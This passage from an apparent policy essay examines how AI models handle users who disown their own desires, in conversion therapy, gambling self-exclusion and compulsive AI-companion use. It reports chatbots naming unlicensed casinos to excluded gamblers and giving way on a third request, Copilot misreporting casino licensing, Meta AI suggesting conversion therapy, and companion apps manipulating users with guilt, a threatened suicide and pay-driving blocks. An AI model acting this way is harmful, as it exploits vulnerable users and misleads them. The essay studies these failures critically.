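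The ruling covers only talk therapy, since Chiles hadn't challenged the ban on physical methods such as electric shocks. The Court sent the case back to the lower courts and didn't find that talk therapy is safe or can change anyone's orientation. Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, added that a law that restricted such therapy without favoring one viewpoint would raise a harder question. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson dissented alone, warning that the decision could undermine states' power to regulate medical care, as Bloomberg Government's *Liberal Bloc Splits in Supreme Court's Conversion Therapy Ruling* (2026) reports.

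Twenty-seven states ban the practice fully or partly, so the effects could be widespread. Christianity Daily's *Washington Therapist's Case Against Counseling Ban Reopened After Supreme Court Decision* (2026) reports that in August a federal court revived a challenge to Washington's ban.

The First Amendment restricts governments, so the ruling leaves an AI company free to decide how its assistant should answer Samuel. The ruling may make it harder for states to decide this for the company. NetChoice, a technology industry group, calls the ruling a warning to states whose AI bills would control what chatbots tell people.

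The majority opinion stresses that Chiles's clients consent, but that is weak reassurance for minors, because a 15-year-old who asks to be straight may be repeating what a parent wants. The opinion's historical argument is better. The Court argued that, on Colorado's reasoning, a state could have banned counselors from affirming gay clients after the American Psychiatric Association listed homosexuality as a mental disorder in 1952. An assistant that defers to current expert opinion takes a similar risk, because the experts may be wrong.

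### A diagnosis that depended on the patient's disapproval

The psychiatric association stopped classing homosexuality as a disorder in 1973, but for some years it kept a diagnosis for people like Samuel. Its 1980 manual, the DSM-III, included "ego-dystonic homosexuality", where "ego-dystonic" describes feelings that conflict with how a person wants to be. To receive the diagnosis, a patient had to want heterosexual relationships and say that their homosexual arousal was unwanted and persistently distressing. Under these criteria, two men could have the same attractions and only the one who objected to his would have a disorder.

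The diagnosis seems to respect the patient, because the psychiatrist treats an attraction as an illness only if the patient rejects it. An assistant relies on the same idea if it withholds a casino's name only from users who disown their craving. But the manual had no matching diagnosis for heterosexuals who wished they were gay, so the patient's disapproval can't have been the only basis for the diagnosis. Psychiatrists must also have already thought that a person might reasonably want to lose same-sex attraction.

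The diagnosis also treated the attraction as the problem. Samuel is distressed because he disapproves of his attraction, and the conflict would end if either the attraction or the disapproval went away. His disapproval doesn't establish which of the two should change. The association dropped the diagnosis in 1987.

Psychiatrists are now much more suspicious of some disavowals. *The World Federation of Societies of Biological Psychiatry guidelines* explain that distress arising only from religious or moral concerns about one's sexual behavior isn't enough for an ICD-11 diagnosis of compulsive sexual behaviour disorder.

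### Feeling addicted to pornography

One reason for this caution is research by the psychologist Joshua Grubbs and others on moral incongruence, the gap between what people do and what they think is right. According to the guidelines, several studies find that people who morally disapprove of pornography are more likely to report being addicted to it. Some people seek treatment because of extreme moral distress, even though their sexual behavior is normal or infrequent.

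In Grubbs's model, people can develop a problem with pornography because they have trouble controlling their use, because they think it wrong and use it anyway, or both. *The Social Representations of Pornography Consumers Among Individuals in Romantic Relationships* points out that this disapproval does not have to be religious, since people can also absorb it from society.

Suppose two users tell an assistant, "I'm addicted to porn." One watches for ten minutes a month and believes it is a sin, while the other watches for four hours a night and keeps missing work. Both disown the desire, but only the second has lost control in any ordinary sense. An assistant that treated both as addicted might give the first user a blocking app and a list of relapse triggers, which would reinforce that user's belief that they are ill.

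It would be just as bad to assume that everyone who feels addicted is merely ashamed. In *Impulsivity and Emotional Dysregulation in Distress and Self-Perceived Pornography Addiction*, a survey of 1,620 Romanians, impulsiveness and difficulty managing emotions were also related to feeling addicted. Researchers haven't always kept the two problems apart. In *Psychological correlates of problematic pornography use*, a review of 97 articles, Sheikhi, Mohammadkhani and Akbari (2026) suggest that results may conflict partly because some questionnaires emphasize loss of control and others emphasize distress. An assistant can ask what happens when the user tries to stop, and what problems the habit is causing them.

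### Testing a disavowal

Those questions suggest ways to separate Samuel from the gambler.

| | The user who joined the exclusion scheme | Samuel |
|---|---|---|
| Would the desire still do harm if nobody disapproved of it? | Yes, because the user would still lose the money | Probably not, because most of the harm comes from shame and rejection |
| Where did the disavowal come from? | Perhaps from reading their own bank statements | From people who taught him shame when he was a child |
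| Would it survive accurate information and acceptance? | Probably, because kindness from others doesn't make the losses welcome | It might well fade |
| What would it cost to satisfy it? | An evening's excitement | Years of effort, and perhaps the chance of a loving partner |

The answers all point the same way here, but each test goes wrong in other cases.

An assistant shouldn't require a desire to be harmful before helping a user get rid of it. A doctoral student might want to lose interest in chess because it keeps them from their thesis. Nobody has shamed the student for playing, and an assistant should readily help even though chess is harmless. But if a desire would do no harm without the stigma, and the user describes it with disgust, that is a warning sign, and the assistant has a reason to ask more before helping.

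As Friedman argued, people can absorb their higher-order attitudes from others, but so many attitudes are learned this way that their origin doesn't settle much about whether they are right. Someone whose parents taught them not to gamble may be right not to, and we learn honesty before we can judge it for ourselves.

A more informative question is whether Samuel would still disown the attraction if he were better informed and had spent time with people who accepted him. He may believe that orientation usually changes with enough effort, or that gay people are never happy, and he could learn otherwise. He may also never have spent an hour with anyone who knew he was gay and didn't mind. If he still wanted to be rid of the attraction after a year among such people, his wish would deserve more weight.

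In the study of Latter-day Saints, 43 people were trying to change in 2022 or had recently stopped, and only 16 were in that position two years later. This drop doesn't show that most had come to accept themselves, because the group's average wish to be exclusively heterosexual fell only from 3.7 to 3.4 on a six-point scale. Many had apparently stopped trying to change but still wished they could, much as a tired gambler might stop trying to quit without coming to approve of gambling.

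Acceptance can also be a form of pressure. A gambler who spends a year among cheerful gamblers may stop objecting to the habit, but we wouldn't say they had discovered what they really wanted. The test is fair only if the people around the user are willing to accept either answer. An assistant can rarely arrange that, but it can at least avoid pushing the user toward one.

The more a user could lose if the assistant wrongly acts on a disavowal, the more evidence the assistant should require before acting on it. If it wrongly declines to name a casino, the gambler loses a few minutes or an evening's fun, so the January exclusion is enough evidence. If it wrongly helps Samuel fight his attraction, he may lose years. The assistant should therefore require much better evidence that Samuel's disavowal would last, even though he disavows his desire at least as strongly as the gambler does.

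### Celibacy without shame

A critic will object that these tests assume a theory of the good life. Someone who counts the loss of a partner as a harm assumes that romantic love is valuable, and a monk might disagree. Deciding that the harm comes from stigma rather than the desire also requires a moral view, which Samuel's pastor would reject. Serving endorsed desires was attractive mainly because the assistant could apply the user's standard instead of its own.

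This objection is partly right. An assistant can reduce the problem by judging harm by the user's own standards. If Samuel says he also wants a partner and is tired of being afraid, those are his own reasons for doubt. The survival test also relies mostly on his judgment, though someone has to decide what counts as accurate information. But the assistant will still rely to some extent on a view of what is good for people. Serving the higher-order desire without any tests wouldn't be neutral either, because it would give the final say to whoever taught Samuel to be ashamed.

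The tests should also allow for people who calmly reject a desire. Ruth is 45, Catholic and attracted to women. She once lived happily with a woman, has gay friends who would welcome her back, and knows her attractions are unlikely to change. She has decided that her faith calls her to celibacy, and asks an assistant to help her plan a year of prayer and find ways to feel less lonely.

Ruth has had information and acceptance, and she still disowns the desire. She is giving up a lot, but she knows from experience what it is. An assistant that answered her with a lecture on internalized shame would be treating her religion as a symptom and ignoring that it may be good for her. Lefevor and colleagues report that religiousness is, on the whole, associated with better health among sexual minorities. They add that staying in a conservative church can bring more stigma and less openness, so the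 assistant shouldn't assume that the choice is painless.

Ruth and Samuel also want different things. Ruth has a second-order volition that the desire not move her, and celibacy can satisfy it while the desire remains. Samuel wants the desire to disappear, which nobody can reliably achieve. An assistant could help Ruth with her plan without suggesting that she can or should become heterosexual. If Samuel later asked for the same help, the assistant should take his request seriously, but first make sure that he isn't choosing celibacy because he thinks every gay relationship ends in misery.

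### How chatbots answer

Few studies have tested how chatbots respond to someone like Samuel. *The Colorful Future of LLMs* (2024), an early study of ChatGPT as a source of support for young queer people, found its answers warm and affirming but long and generic. When one user asked whether to come out to friends at school, ChatGPT ignored how open the user already was. A similar reply to Samuel might encourage him to be proud of who he is without addressing the risk that he could lose his home.

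In April 2025, the advocacy group GLAAD tested Meta AI, which had just received Meta's Llama 4 models. The Advocate, an LGBTQ magazine, reported that the chatbot suggested conversion therapy as a possible treatment. GLAAD's *Build for Everyone* (2026) includes a case study on AI systems and misinformation about conversion therapy. According to Axios' *GLAAD warns AI could deepen anti-LGBTQ bias* (2026), the GLAAD report cites Llama 4's recommendation of the practice as one of the harms.

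GLAAD campaigns on this issue, and tests of one company's assistant in 2025 can't show how assistants in general behave now. Developers who want to find out should test more than the first reply, because each repeated request gives a chatbot more reason to think the user wants conversion therapy. After six years of trying, Samuel will probably ask more than once.

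## Gambling requests from users who have asked to be stopped

Samuel has no reliable way to get rid of the desire he disowns, but a gambler who wants to stop can get help from a national self-exclusion scheme. The user who asks for a betting site at 1 a.m. joined one in January, so licensed companies must refuse their bets. AI assistants have no such duty, and in 2026 journalists and researchers found that popular chatbots often name casinos that ignore these schemes.

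### How the schemes work

Once a gambler signs up for a national self-exclusion scheme, every online gambling company licensed in that country must turn them away until the exclusion ends. Britain's scheme is GAMSTOP, Germany's Oasis, the Netherlands' Cruks and Sweden's Spelpaus. *AI chatbots lure vulnerable gamblers to unlicensed betting websites* (Peigné and Portocarrero, 2026) describes GAMSTOP and Oasis as mandatory for locally regulated firms. Casinos without a local license are outside the schemes and don't give players the same legal protection.

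Some programs also exclude people who never asked to be excluded. *Gambling Behavior of Excluded Gamblers in a Multi-venue Exclusion System*, a Swiss study, explains that venues may bar someone because staff or relatives have noticed high losses. The ban may protect the person, but it doesn't show that they disown the desire to bet.

### How often people gamble anyway

According to the Swiss study, reviews of exclusion programs have found reductions in gambling or the problems it causes. But breaches are common. In *Gambling Despite Nationwide Self-Exclusion*, a survey of online gamblers in Sweden, 38 percent of those who had excluded themselves gambled during the exclusion. The paper also cites a meta-analysis of older programs at physical casinos, in which 8 to 55 percent of people got back into a casino that was supposed to refuse them, a range too wide to suggest a typical figure.

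Håkansson and Komzia (2023), in *Self-exclusion and breaching of self-exclusion from gambling*, repeated the Swedish research with 1,505 people who had gambled in the past year. Nine percent, or about 135 people, had excluded themselves, so any breach rate from such a survey is based on a small group. The researchers note that breaches typically involve online companies outside the country's scheme.

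*Self-exclusion from gambling*, a critical review, argues that exclusion does little to reduce harm across a population, because registers leave out much of the market and governments enforce the rules inconsistently. It cites a study of people who had signed lifetime exclusions. After an average of six years, only 13 percent had not gambled at all.

That figure counts a person who placed one bet in six years as a failure, just like a person who bet every week. Breach rates also can't show how much these people would have gambled without the exclusion. Still, most of the self-excluded gamblers in the Swedish survey reported no breach, so an assistant shouldn't assume that the user will find a way to bet however the assistant responds. The user has asked for the name of a site that will accept their bets, and the exclusion makes such a site harder to find.

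### The tests of March 2026

Investigate Europe, a group of journalists, spent two weeks testing seven chatbots (ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and Le Chat) in ten European countries. The reporters wrote in each country's language and asked, among other things, for casinos with large bonuses. Three-quarters of the replies recommended sites without a European license.

When the reporters asked for British casinos outside GAMSTOP, all seven chatbots named some. Few people would ask for that unless they had excluded themselves, so the request resembles the 1 a.m. user's, although the reporters didn't say they had excluded themselves. Some chatbots also promoted such casinos. Gemini told German users that the ones outside Oasis "offer more freedom", though an unwilling gambler might not see access to them as freedom.

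The Guardian and Investigate Europe tested five of the chatbots in Britain. According to eWeek's *AI Chatbots Point Users to Illegal Gambling Sites, Investigation Finds* (2026), reporters used six prompts and got all five to recommend illegal operators. Meta AI called GAMSTOP's restrictions "a real pain". Only Copilot and ChatGPT began any of their answers with a health warning, and only two of the five mentioned support services for addiction.

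The assistants often named the casinos they were warning users about. ChatGPT listed casinos outside GAMSTOP and told players to do their own safety checks. In France, Copilot listed ten casinos, cited the risk of fraud and added that it did not "encourage their use". A user with a strong craving can easily skip such a warning and go straight to the list.

Peigné and Portocarrero found that Claude was the most likely to avoid naming unlicensed operators altogether, although it was also one of the seven that named casinos outside GAMSTOP. OpenAI told them that ChatGPT refuses requests that facilitate illicit behavior and that in this case "it did so", offering facts and lawful alternatives instead. That is hard to reconcile with ChatGPT's list of casinos outside GAMSTOP, or with the ten casinos it recommended in Greece, all of which were on the regulator's blacklist.

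Paulo Dimas, who heads the Center for Responsible AI in Portugal, blames the training data. He says illegal operators fill the internet with promotional pages, and models learn to describe gambling in the language of those pages. This would explain why a chatbot might praise a casino for escaping the rules, though the reporters didn't test this.

### The Dutch test of ten assistants

A second test, published on 30 September 2026, came from the gambling business. *Ai‑aanbieders verspreiden valse informatie over illegale goksites* (Van der Beek, 2026) explains that KVA, which published the test, is a quality label for websites that earn commission by referring players to online casinos. The consultancy XY Legal Solutions carried out the test, according to *New study finds AI assistants wrongly label unlicensed casinos as KSA-approved* (Evans, 2026), and also set up KVA, according to Focus Gaming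 News' *Study warns unlicensed gambling operators share personal data*. Websites that refer players to licensed casinos presumably lose money when a chatbot sends those players elsewhere, which is a reason to check the results. But anyone can compare the casino names with the Dutch regulator's public register, and the findings resemble those of the journalists.

*Onderzoek KVA* (Noeken, 2026) describes how researchers put three series of three questions to each of ten assistants. One series was neutral, and the others pressed harder for unlicensed sites. All ten assistants named at least one unlicensed operator. *Dutch Study Finds AI Chatbots Present Unlicensed Casinos As KSA-Approved* (Walsh, 2026) reports that four did so after a single question. In the series presented as research, five assistants, including Claude and Gemini, refused twice and then gave names on the third attempt.

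A refusal that gives way on the third request offers little protection from a craving, because someone who badly wants to bet will probably ask three times. Asking again does not by itself give the assistant a new reason to help.

Copilot produced a list of supposedly legal casinos that included unlicensed ones, and wrongly claimed that every casino on it was connected to Cruks. A self-excluded gambler who believed this might expect an unlicensed casino to turn them away when it would take their bet. KVA cautions that its sample is only indicative and that answers can change with the model, the settings and the time of the question.

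### Betting tips after a disclosure

The chatbots in those tests had to infer that the person might have a gambling problem. In 2025 the CNET journalist Jon Reed was more direct. He asked ChatGPT and Gemini for sports betting advice, asked a question that mentioned problem gambling, and then asked for betting advice again. Both chatbots gave him tips without acknowledging the disclosure, according to Tulane University's *CNET* (2025).

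Yumei He, who teaches management science at Tulane, suggested that the models probably gave more weight to the betting messages than to the one about problem gambling. "You're diluting the safety keyword," He said of repeating the request for tips. Messages both before and after the disclosure would contribute to this. The test didn't isolate the cause, but a researcher could do so by keeping the disclosure the same and varying the number of betting questions before and after it.

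Nobody seems to have published a repeat of Reed's test on newer models. The 2026 tests used more recent chatbots but examined whether they would name unlicensed casinos, so it is unclear whether current models would take the disclosure into account. If He is right, the January message is even more likely to lose its influence, because two months of other conversations may separate it from the March request.

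### Gabi, a chatbot with therapists behind it

Developers can also build a chatbot specifically for people with gambling problems. Weragoda, in *Gabi*, describes one that Flinders University and a public gambling therapy service developed in South Australia with the American company Scalable Care. The team held ten design sessions with gamblers and counselors. Psychiatrists and nurses from outside the team rated Gabi's replies to messages that suggested a risk of suicide, and the developers used the ratings to improve the chatbot.

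Therapists could read every conversation and checked them each weekday morning. Outside office hours, Gabi offered guided self-help and the number of a gambling helpline. A user at 1 a.m. would therefore be talking only to software, although a therapist might read the exchange a few hours later.

The trial enrolled 31 people, 29 of them men, who could use Gabi as much or as little as they liked for 28 days. Twenty were 30 or younger. Gabi referred two participants to the therapy service. One completed a course of cognitive behavioral therapy, and the other turned therapy down but kept talking to Gabi. Therapists followed up with two participants who had expressed distress, and neither needed further help. The team recorded no critical incidents.

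Some participants tested Gabi, a chatbot for gambling problems, by asking how to get the most from their bets. One asked it to pick a number and a color, then asked which square to bet on. Gabi replied that it appreciated the imagination but was there only to help with gambling harm. A general assistant should respond in roughly the same way, but Gabi's task was easier because people who open a chatbot for gambling problems have already accepted that it won't help them bet. People use a general assistant for many other things.

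The trial tested whether people could and would use Gabi, and didn't measure whether they gambled less. Weragoda writes that the participants would not otherwise have sought help, but a trial without a comparison group can't establish that. The trial also had so few participants that the absence of critical incidents is only weak evidence of safety. The team plans a randomized trial with 66 people who are seeking therapy.

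### Five replies at 1 a.m.

The best reply to the user depends on whether they are giving in to the craving or have changed their mind, and the assistant can't be sure which.

| Reply | If the user is giving in to a craving | If the user has changed their mind |
|---|---|---|
| Comply and name a site | Supplies what the exclusion was keeping from them | Gives them what they want, but from an unlicensed casino |
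| Remind them of January, then name a site if they still want it | Helps only if they had forgotten | Costs them a few seconds |
| Delay, and offer to discuss it tomorrow | Gives the craving time to pass | Costs them a day |
| Decline, but listen if they say their plans have changed | Protects them unless they claim to have reconsidered | Costs them an explanation |
| Hold to the January request until the exclusion ends | Protects them even if they claim to have reconsidered | Refuses something they now endorse until July |

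Delay gives the assistant evidence it can't get by asking questions. A person with a craving can say "I've thought about it and I'm fine now" just as easily as someone who really has thought about it, but the two may behave differently the next day.

Suppose 100 self-excluded users ask where to bet, and only 10 have really changed their minds. The assistant asks everyone to wait a day. Nine of those 10 ask again, but only 18 of the other 90 do. The share of returning users who have changed their minds is now 9 out of 27, or 33 percent. If the same proportions of each group asked again after a second day's wait, the share would rise to about 69 percent.

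These numbers are invented. The second wait would probably work less well than the first, because people who return after one day are likely to have the most persistent cravings. Delaying also doesn't commit the assistant to helping later. If it says "ask me again tomorrow and I'll give you a name", it sets a time for the user to gamble. The assistant could instead offer to talk about whether the user still wants the exclusion.

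But this user's change of mind doesn't make it a good idea to name a site. Licensed sites must still refuse their bets, so the assistant could only usefully name one that ignores the scheme. Such a site may not pay out, and Focus Gaming News reports that a KVA study of six unlicensed sites found that some shared players' personal data with third parties. The assistant should therefore decline to name a site whichever kind of user is asking, but be honest that the reason differs. It can tell someone who has reconsidered that the problem is the casino, without insisting that they secretly want to stop.

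The user's change of mind matters more for other requests, such as help understanding betting odds or making a budget for when the exclusion ends. An assistant still following the January request might refuse both, while one that accepted the change could help, since neither involves an unlicensed casino.

### Consent given in advance

When the user joined the scheme in January, they agreed that gambling companies could refuse them in March, even if they objected by then. This advance consent covers only what the user agreed to. They gave it to gambling companies, not to the assistant, so the assistant has no permission to ignore the user when they say they have changed their mind.

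The assistant could have asked for that permission. When the user mentioned the exclusion in January, it might have replied, "Do you want me to refuse too, and for how long? What should I do if you tell me you've changed your mind?" The user could then have set the terms while thinking clearly about nights like the one in March. If they had answered "refuse until July, even if I beg", the assistant would have had a much stronger reason to refuse.

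People can usually withdraw consent whenever they like, but the reason for allowing this is much weaker when a user wants an assistant to drop a refusal they asked for earlier. A patient who agreed to an operation last week can refuse it this morning, and it would be outrageous for the surgeon to operate anyway, because the surgeon would be doing something to the patient's body. An assistant that declines to name a casino does nothing to the user, and withdrawing consent to the refusal would mean requiring the assistant to help. The reason would be strong again if the assistant were blocking the user's bank transfers.

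Such a request would be useless during a craving if the user could cancel it instantly, but if they could never cancel it, the assistant might enforce a decision that no longer made sense. A sensible default would resemble the usual rule for deposit limits. The user could make the assistant stricter at any time, but a request to make it less strict would take effect after a day or a week, unless they had chosen a different rule in January.

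Some changes would justify a quicker response. Suppose the user had excluded themselves because a Parkinson's drug was making them gamble compulsively, and their doctor has since taken them off it. The reason for the request may no longer apply. The assistant can't verify the story, but the user has given it a reason to consider besides their wish to bet. When the exclusion period ends, the assistant should ask what the user wants now instead of continuing to enforce an expired request.

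The refusal should also be narrow, because some requests from self-excluded gamblers aren't for help to place a bet. One may need to know how to complain about a casino that won't return their money, and another may be a student with homework about the probabilities of roulette.

### What the assistant has to remember

An assistant can honor the January request only if it still has a record of it. Without memory between conversations, it won't know in March that the user ever asked. But a record that someone has a gambling problem is sensitive. A partner who shares the account might see it, or it might be stolen. A gambling advertiser would find it very useful for choosing whom to target.

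The assistant can reduce the risk by storing the instruction without the reasons for it. "Don't help me find places to bet before 31 July" is enough, with no mention of the user's debts, their diagnosis or the conversation in which they admitted lying to their partner. The user should be able to see the note, and the assistant should delete it when it expires unless the user renews it.

It is harder to decide whether the user should be able to delete the note before then. People should generally be able to delete what a company stores about them, but a note the user can delete at 1 a.m. won't protect them for long. The company could let users choose in January whether a deletion takes effect immediately or after a delay. Someone who cares more about privacy than protection could choose immediate deletion.

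Another protection requires no memory of the user. KVA wants AI companies to check the legal status of casinos against the official license register. An assistant that did this and named only licensed sites would send self-excluded users to companies that have to refuse them under the national scheme, even if the users had never told the assistant about the exclusion. The assistant could still give betting tips or encourage gambling, so the January message would still be useful. But naming only licensed sites would have prevented the main failure in the European tests without asking anyone to reveal a gambling problem.

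### Users who never asked to be stopped

Most adults who ask where to bet have not excluded themselves, so for them the assistant has no earlier request to weigh against the new one. If someone wants a site for a £10 bet on the Grand National, the assistant can name a licensed one and explain how to check the license. It shouldn't ask them to prove that they endorse the desire to bet, or make them wait a day.

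Some users have excluded themselves from gambling but haven't told the assistant. The license check protects them if they make an ordinary request. When a user asks specifically for a casino that their national scheme doesn't cover, the assistant has good reason to suspect an exclusion, although a journalist or researcher might ask the same thing. The assistant can explain to any of them how the scheme works without naming a casino.

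A person in Reed's position is different again, because they have disclosed a problem without asking anyone to stop them. Someone can think they gamble too much and still want to bet on Saturday's match. The assistant shouldn't treat the disclosure as a promise to quit, but it also shouldn't ignore the disclosure and give betting tips. It could say, "You mentioned that gambling has been a problem. Do you want help with this bet, or with not making it?" If they say they want to stop, the assistant can offer to refuse such requests in future and tell them how to join the national scheme.

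## Compulsive use of AI companions

A gambler who asks an AI assistant for help is turning to something separate from the casino. People who want to spend less time with an AI companion, a chatbot they use for friendship, romance or role-play, may not have this separation. If they ask the companion to help them stay away, they have to open the app, and the time they spend getting help adds to the use they want to cut.

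The company that runs the companion may also lose money if the help works. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, explain that many companion apps earn money from advertising, subscriptions or in-app purchases, all of which bring in more when people stay longer.

But a companion can give people something they value on reflection. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites evidence that talking to one relieves momentary loneliness about as well as talking to another person. Most users also seem to use companions in moderation. MIT Media Lab's *Supportive?* describes a survey of 404 regular users, in which 15 percent used a companion every day and more than 90 percent said their sessions lasted less than an hour.

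### Accounts from people who tried to stop

Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, analyzed 334 Reddit posts and comments in which people described their own chatbot use as addictive. They identified three types:

- **Escapist roleplay** (125 cases): people become absorbed in stories they create with fictional characters.
- **Pseudosocial companion** (86 cases): people become attached to a chatbot as if it were a friend or partner.
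- **Epistemic rabbit hole** (13 cases): people compulsively ask open-ended questions, often of a general assistant such as ChatGPT.

The other entries didn't show a clear type. Shen and colleagues trace all three types to what they call the "AI Genie" phenomenon, in which users get exactly what they want with very little effort. Slot machines, by contrast, keep people playing partly because they can't predict the reward. Of the 197 entries that described symptoms, 45 described a relapse. Two people who were trying to cut down dreamed about using a chatbot.

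In 79 entries, people said whether something they had tried had helped. The most common approach was to cut down or stop, often by deleting the app. Thirteen people found this helpful and 15 didn't. Replacing the chatbot with something similar, such as writing stories, drawing or a hobby, helped role-players in 18 of 19 cases. Spending more time with real people helped all four companion users who reported trying it, but none of the three role-players.

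That last difference is based on only seven people. If four of the seven were going to succeed whatever their type, there is a 1 in 35 chance that they would be exactly the four companion users. This is suggestive, but researchers who compare many strategies across three types will find some neat patterns by chance. The difference makes sense, though, since someone who misses a partner needs a different substitute from someone who misses a story. When someone asks an assistant for help quitting, it should probably start by asking what they use the chatbot for.

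*Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues, 2026; first released July 2025) analyzes 318 posts by people who gave their age as 13 to 17 on a forum about Character.AI, an app for talking to characters that users create. In 60 of the posts, teenagers were frustrated that they used the app so much and couldn't stop. Some had deleted and reinstalled it many times, often going back when they felt low. Others lost interest with little struggle once they made friends or started a relationship.

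Many of the teenagers asked other forum members how to quit. Adults can also join groups such as Internet and Technology Addicts Anonymous, a twelve-step fellowship modelled on Alcoholics Anonymous. These groups offer company that doesn't depend on the app, which may matter most to people who are attached to a companion. Quitting completely is more practical for someone with a chatbot boyfriend than for someone who can't stop questioning an assistant they need for work.

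### The limits of Reddit posts

Neither study can show how common these problems are. Both teams searched for posts about addiction, so they found people who already thought they had a problem. Contented users and people who had deleted the app and forgotten about it had little reason to write such posts. The teenagers' posts came from 291 accounts on a forum with over 2.5 million members. Namvarpour and colleagues also used a language model to find posts by teenagers, and couldn't verify anyone's age.

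Both teams selected posts about addiction and then checked them against a standard list of signs that includes withdrawal, conflict and relapse, so they were bound to find some. Flayelle and colleagues criticized similar circular research on other supposed behavioral addictions. Even so, only 15 of the teenagers' 318 posts described a relapse. The posts better support a narrower claim, that some people sincerely want to stop using a chatbot and repeatedly fail.

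### How companions respond to a goodbye

People often say goodbye to a chatbot before they leave, especially after a long conversation. The app can use this signal to try to keep them from leaving.

De Freitas and colleagues tested how six popular apps respond when a user says goodbye. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, write the user's side of 1,200 short conversations, 200 on each app, and say goodbye after four exchanges. The researchers counted a reply as manipulative if, for example, it made the user feel guilty, hinted at something they would miss by leaving, or ignored the goodbye.

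On average, 37.4 percent of replies from five of the apps were manipulative. The rates were 59 percent for PolyBuzz, 57 percent for Talkie, 31 percent for Replika, 26.5 percent for Character.AI and 13.5 percent for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, focuses on well-being and produced no manipulative replies, so a companion app can evidently let users leave without manipulating them. The test can't show that the other companies planned these replies. Users write many of the characters, and a model trained on user feedback might learn to discourage users from leaving without anyone intending it.

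The researchers then tested whether such replies work. They had 1,161 American adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then send a goodbye message. The chatbot's reply was varied at random, and participants could then leave or continue for up to ten minutes.

| Chatbot's reply to the goodbye | Average extra time | Average extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| Wishes the user a peaceful day | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
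| Says it has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| Describes grabbing the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Complains that the user hasn't answered | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Says it needs the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

People stayed out of curiosity when the chatbot hinted that it had more to say, and anger led them to send more messages after all the manipulative replies. Enjoyment didn't explain why they stayed. The researchers also read 250 conversations that continued after such a reply, and in about three-quarters of them the person repeated that they wanted to leave. Many were just being polite. An app that measured engagement would count these extra messages as a success.

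The participants were talking to an unfamiliar AI companion and said goodbye because the researchers told them to, so the experiment doesn't show how well these replies work on someone with a strong craving. Staying an extra minute and a half is also far from addiction. But the extra time could add up for someone who says goodbye every night, and someone struggling to leave may find the reply harder to ignore. In a later experiment, the same tactics made people more likely to say they would stop using the app, so a company that relies on them may eventually lose customers.

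### Relationships that are hard to end

In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) studied what happens over months of use by interviewing 16 young adults who were or had been in romantic relationships with AI companions. Thirteen of them also shared parts of their chats. Some participants used dedicated companion apps, while others had formed relationships with general assistants, including ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek.

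The companions nearly always ended their messages with a question, which left users few natural places to stop. When one participant mentioned being tired of studying, his companion replied that it wondered whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. A woman tried to end a relationship with a possessive character on Character.AI, which a user had based on someone with a mental illness in a book. The character threatened to kill itself, and the threat left her afraid to try another AI relationship.

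Sometimes the company stood to earn money directly from a conflict. One participant's AI boyfriend would angrily block her during arguments, and she had to win him back. The arguments quickly used up her free messages for the day, and then she had to pay for more.

Chen and Hiniker recommend that companions accept a breakup gracefully and stop trying to make every relationship more intense. Their sample was small, and participants chose which chats to share, so the most dramatic examples may not be typical. Participants also described returning for reasons other than the companions' design. In *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), a related paper, one woman said she couldn't stay broken up for even a few days because she had nobody to tell when she found something fun or good to eat. "It feels like taking drugs," she said. Another participant returned after about a year because he was lonely.

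Apps can make leaving harder even while users are deleting their accounts. Shen and colleagues quote a message that Character.AI showed at that point, warning users that they would lose "the love that we shared".

### Whether this is an addiction

Many researchers doubt that compulsive use of AI companions is an addiction. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, describes a review by Impram, Szabo and colleagues in Addictive Behaviors Reports. The reviewers accept that people form meaningful connections with chatbots and robots, but conclude that the 12 studies they examined do not show true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioral addiction, and that people's involvement varies widely.

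*Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a review of research on problematic AI use, notes that there is no official diagnosis of addiction to social chatbots. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* describes a survey of 1,000 users in which 76 percent showed light to moderate dependence. But a satirical questionnaire also found 69 percent of people addicted to their friends. A scale that finds most users dependent may be measuring how useful or enjoyable they find the chatbot.

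Shen and colleagues reply to the skeptics that the Reddit users they studied describe real harm, such as neglected schoolwork. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks nobody is suffering, but it doesn't establish a new disorder. Heavy use may be a way of coping with a different problem, as critics of the gaming disorder diagnosis argued about gaming.

Someone can also try and fail to stop without having a disorder. Suppose Leah talks to her AI companion for 40 minutes every night and wishes she didn't. She has deleted the app five times in four months and always reinstalled it within a week. She sleeps enough, sees her friends and does well at work. If doctors applied the criteria for gaming disorder to chatbots, Leah probably wouldn't meet them, because her use causes no significant impairment and only mild distress.

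Leah still disowns the desire she acts on, as Frankfurt's unwilling addict does. But her craving needn't be irresistible for her to keep giving in to it. The companion gives her something she likes at the end of the day, and she hasn't found anything to replace it. People break diets for similar reasons. An assistant can help Leah use the app less without telling her she is an addict.

The assistant should also ask why Leah wants to stop. One participant in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* left an AI companion because of shame and returned because of loneliness. If embarrassment is Leah's only reason, she may need reassurance more than help quitting. If she wants the time for other things, that reason would remain even if nobody disapproved.

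### When a companion suddenly disappears

Cutting people off from an AI companion can cause considerable distress, though it would be the simplest way to stop compulsive use. When Replika removed erotic role-play from its app, users responded with grief and anger. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*, a clinical review, compares these reactions to withdrawal, even if doctors couldn't diagnose an addiction.

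Smaller changes can have a similar effect. Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*, reports on a study in which some users grieved when a company updated their companion's personality. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, active Replika users expected to mourn their companion more than any other technology that researchers asked about, though less than a pet. People are often heartbroken when they lose a pet, and we don't conclude that they were addicted to it. This is a reason not to treat grief over an AI companion as a symptom of addiction.

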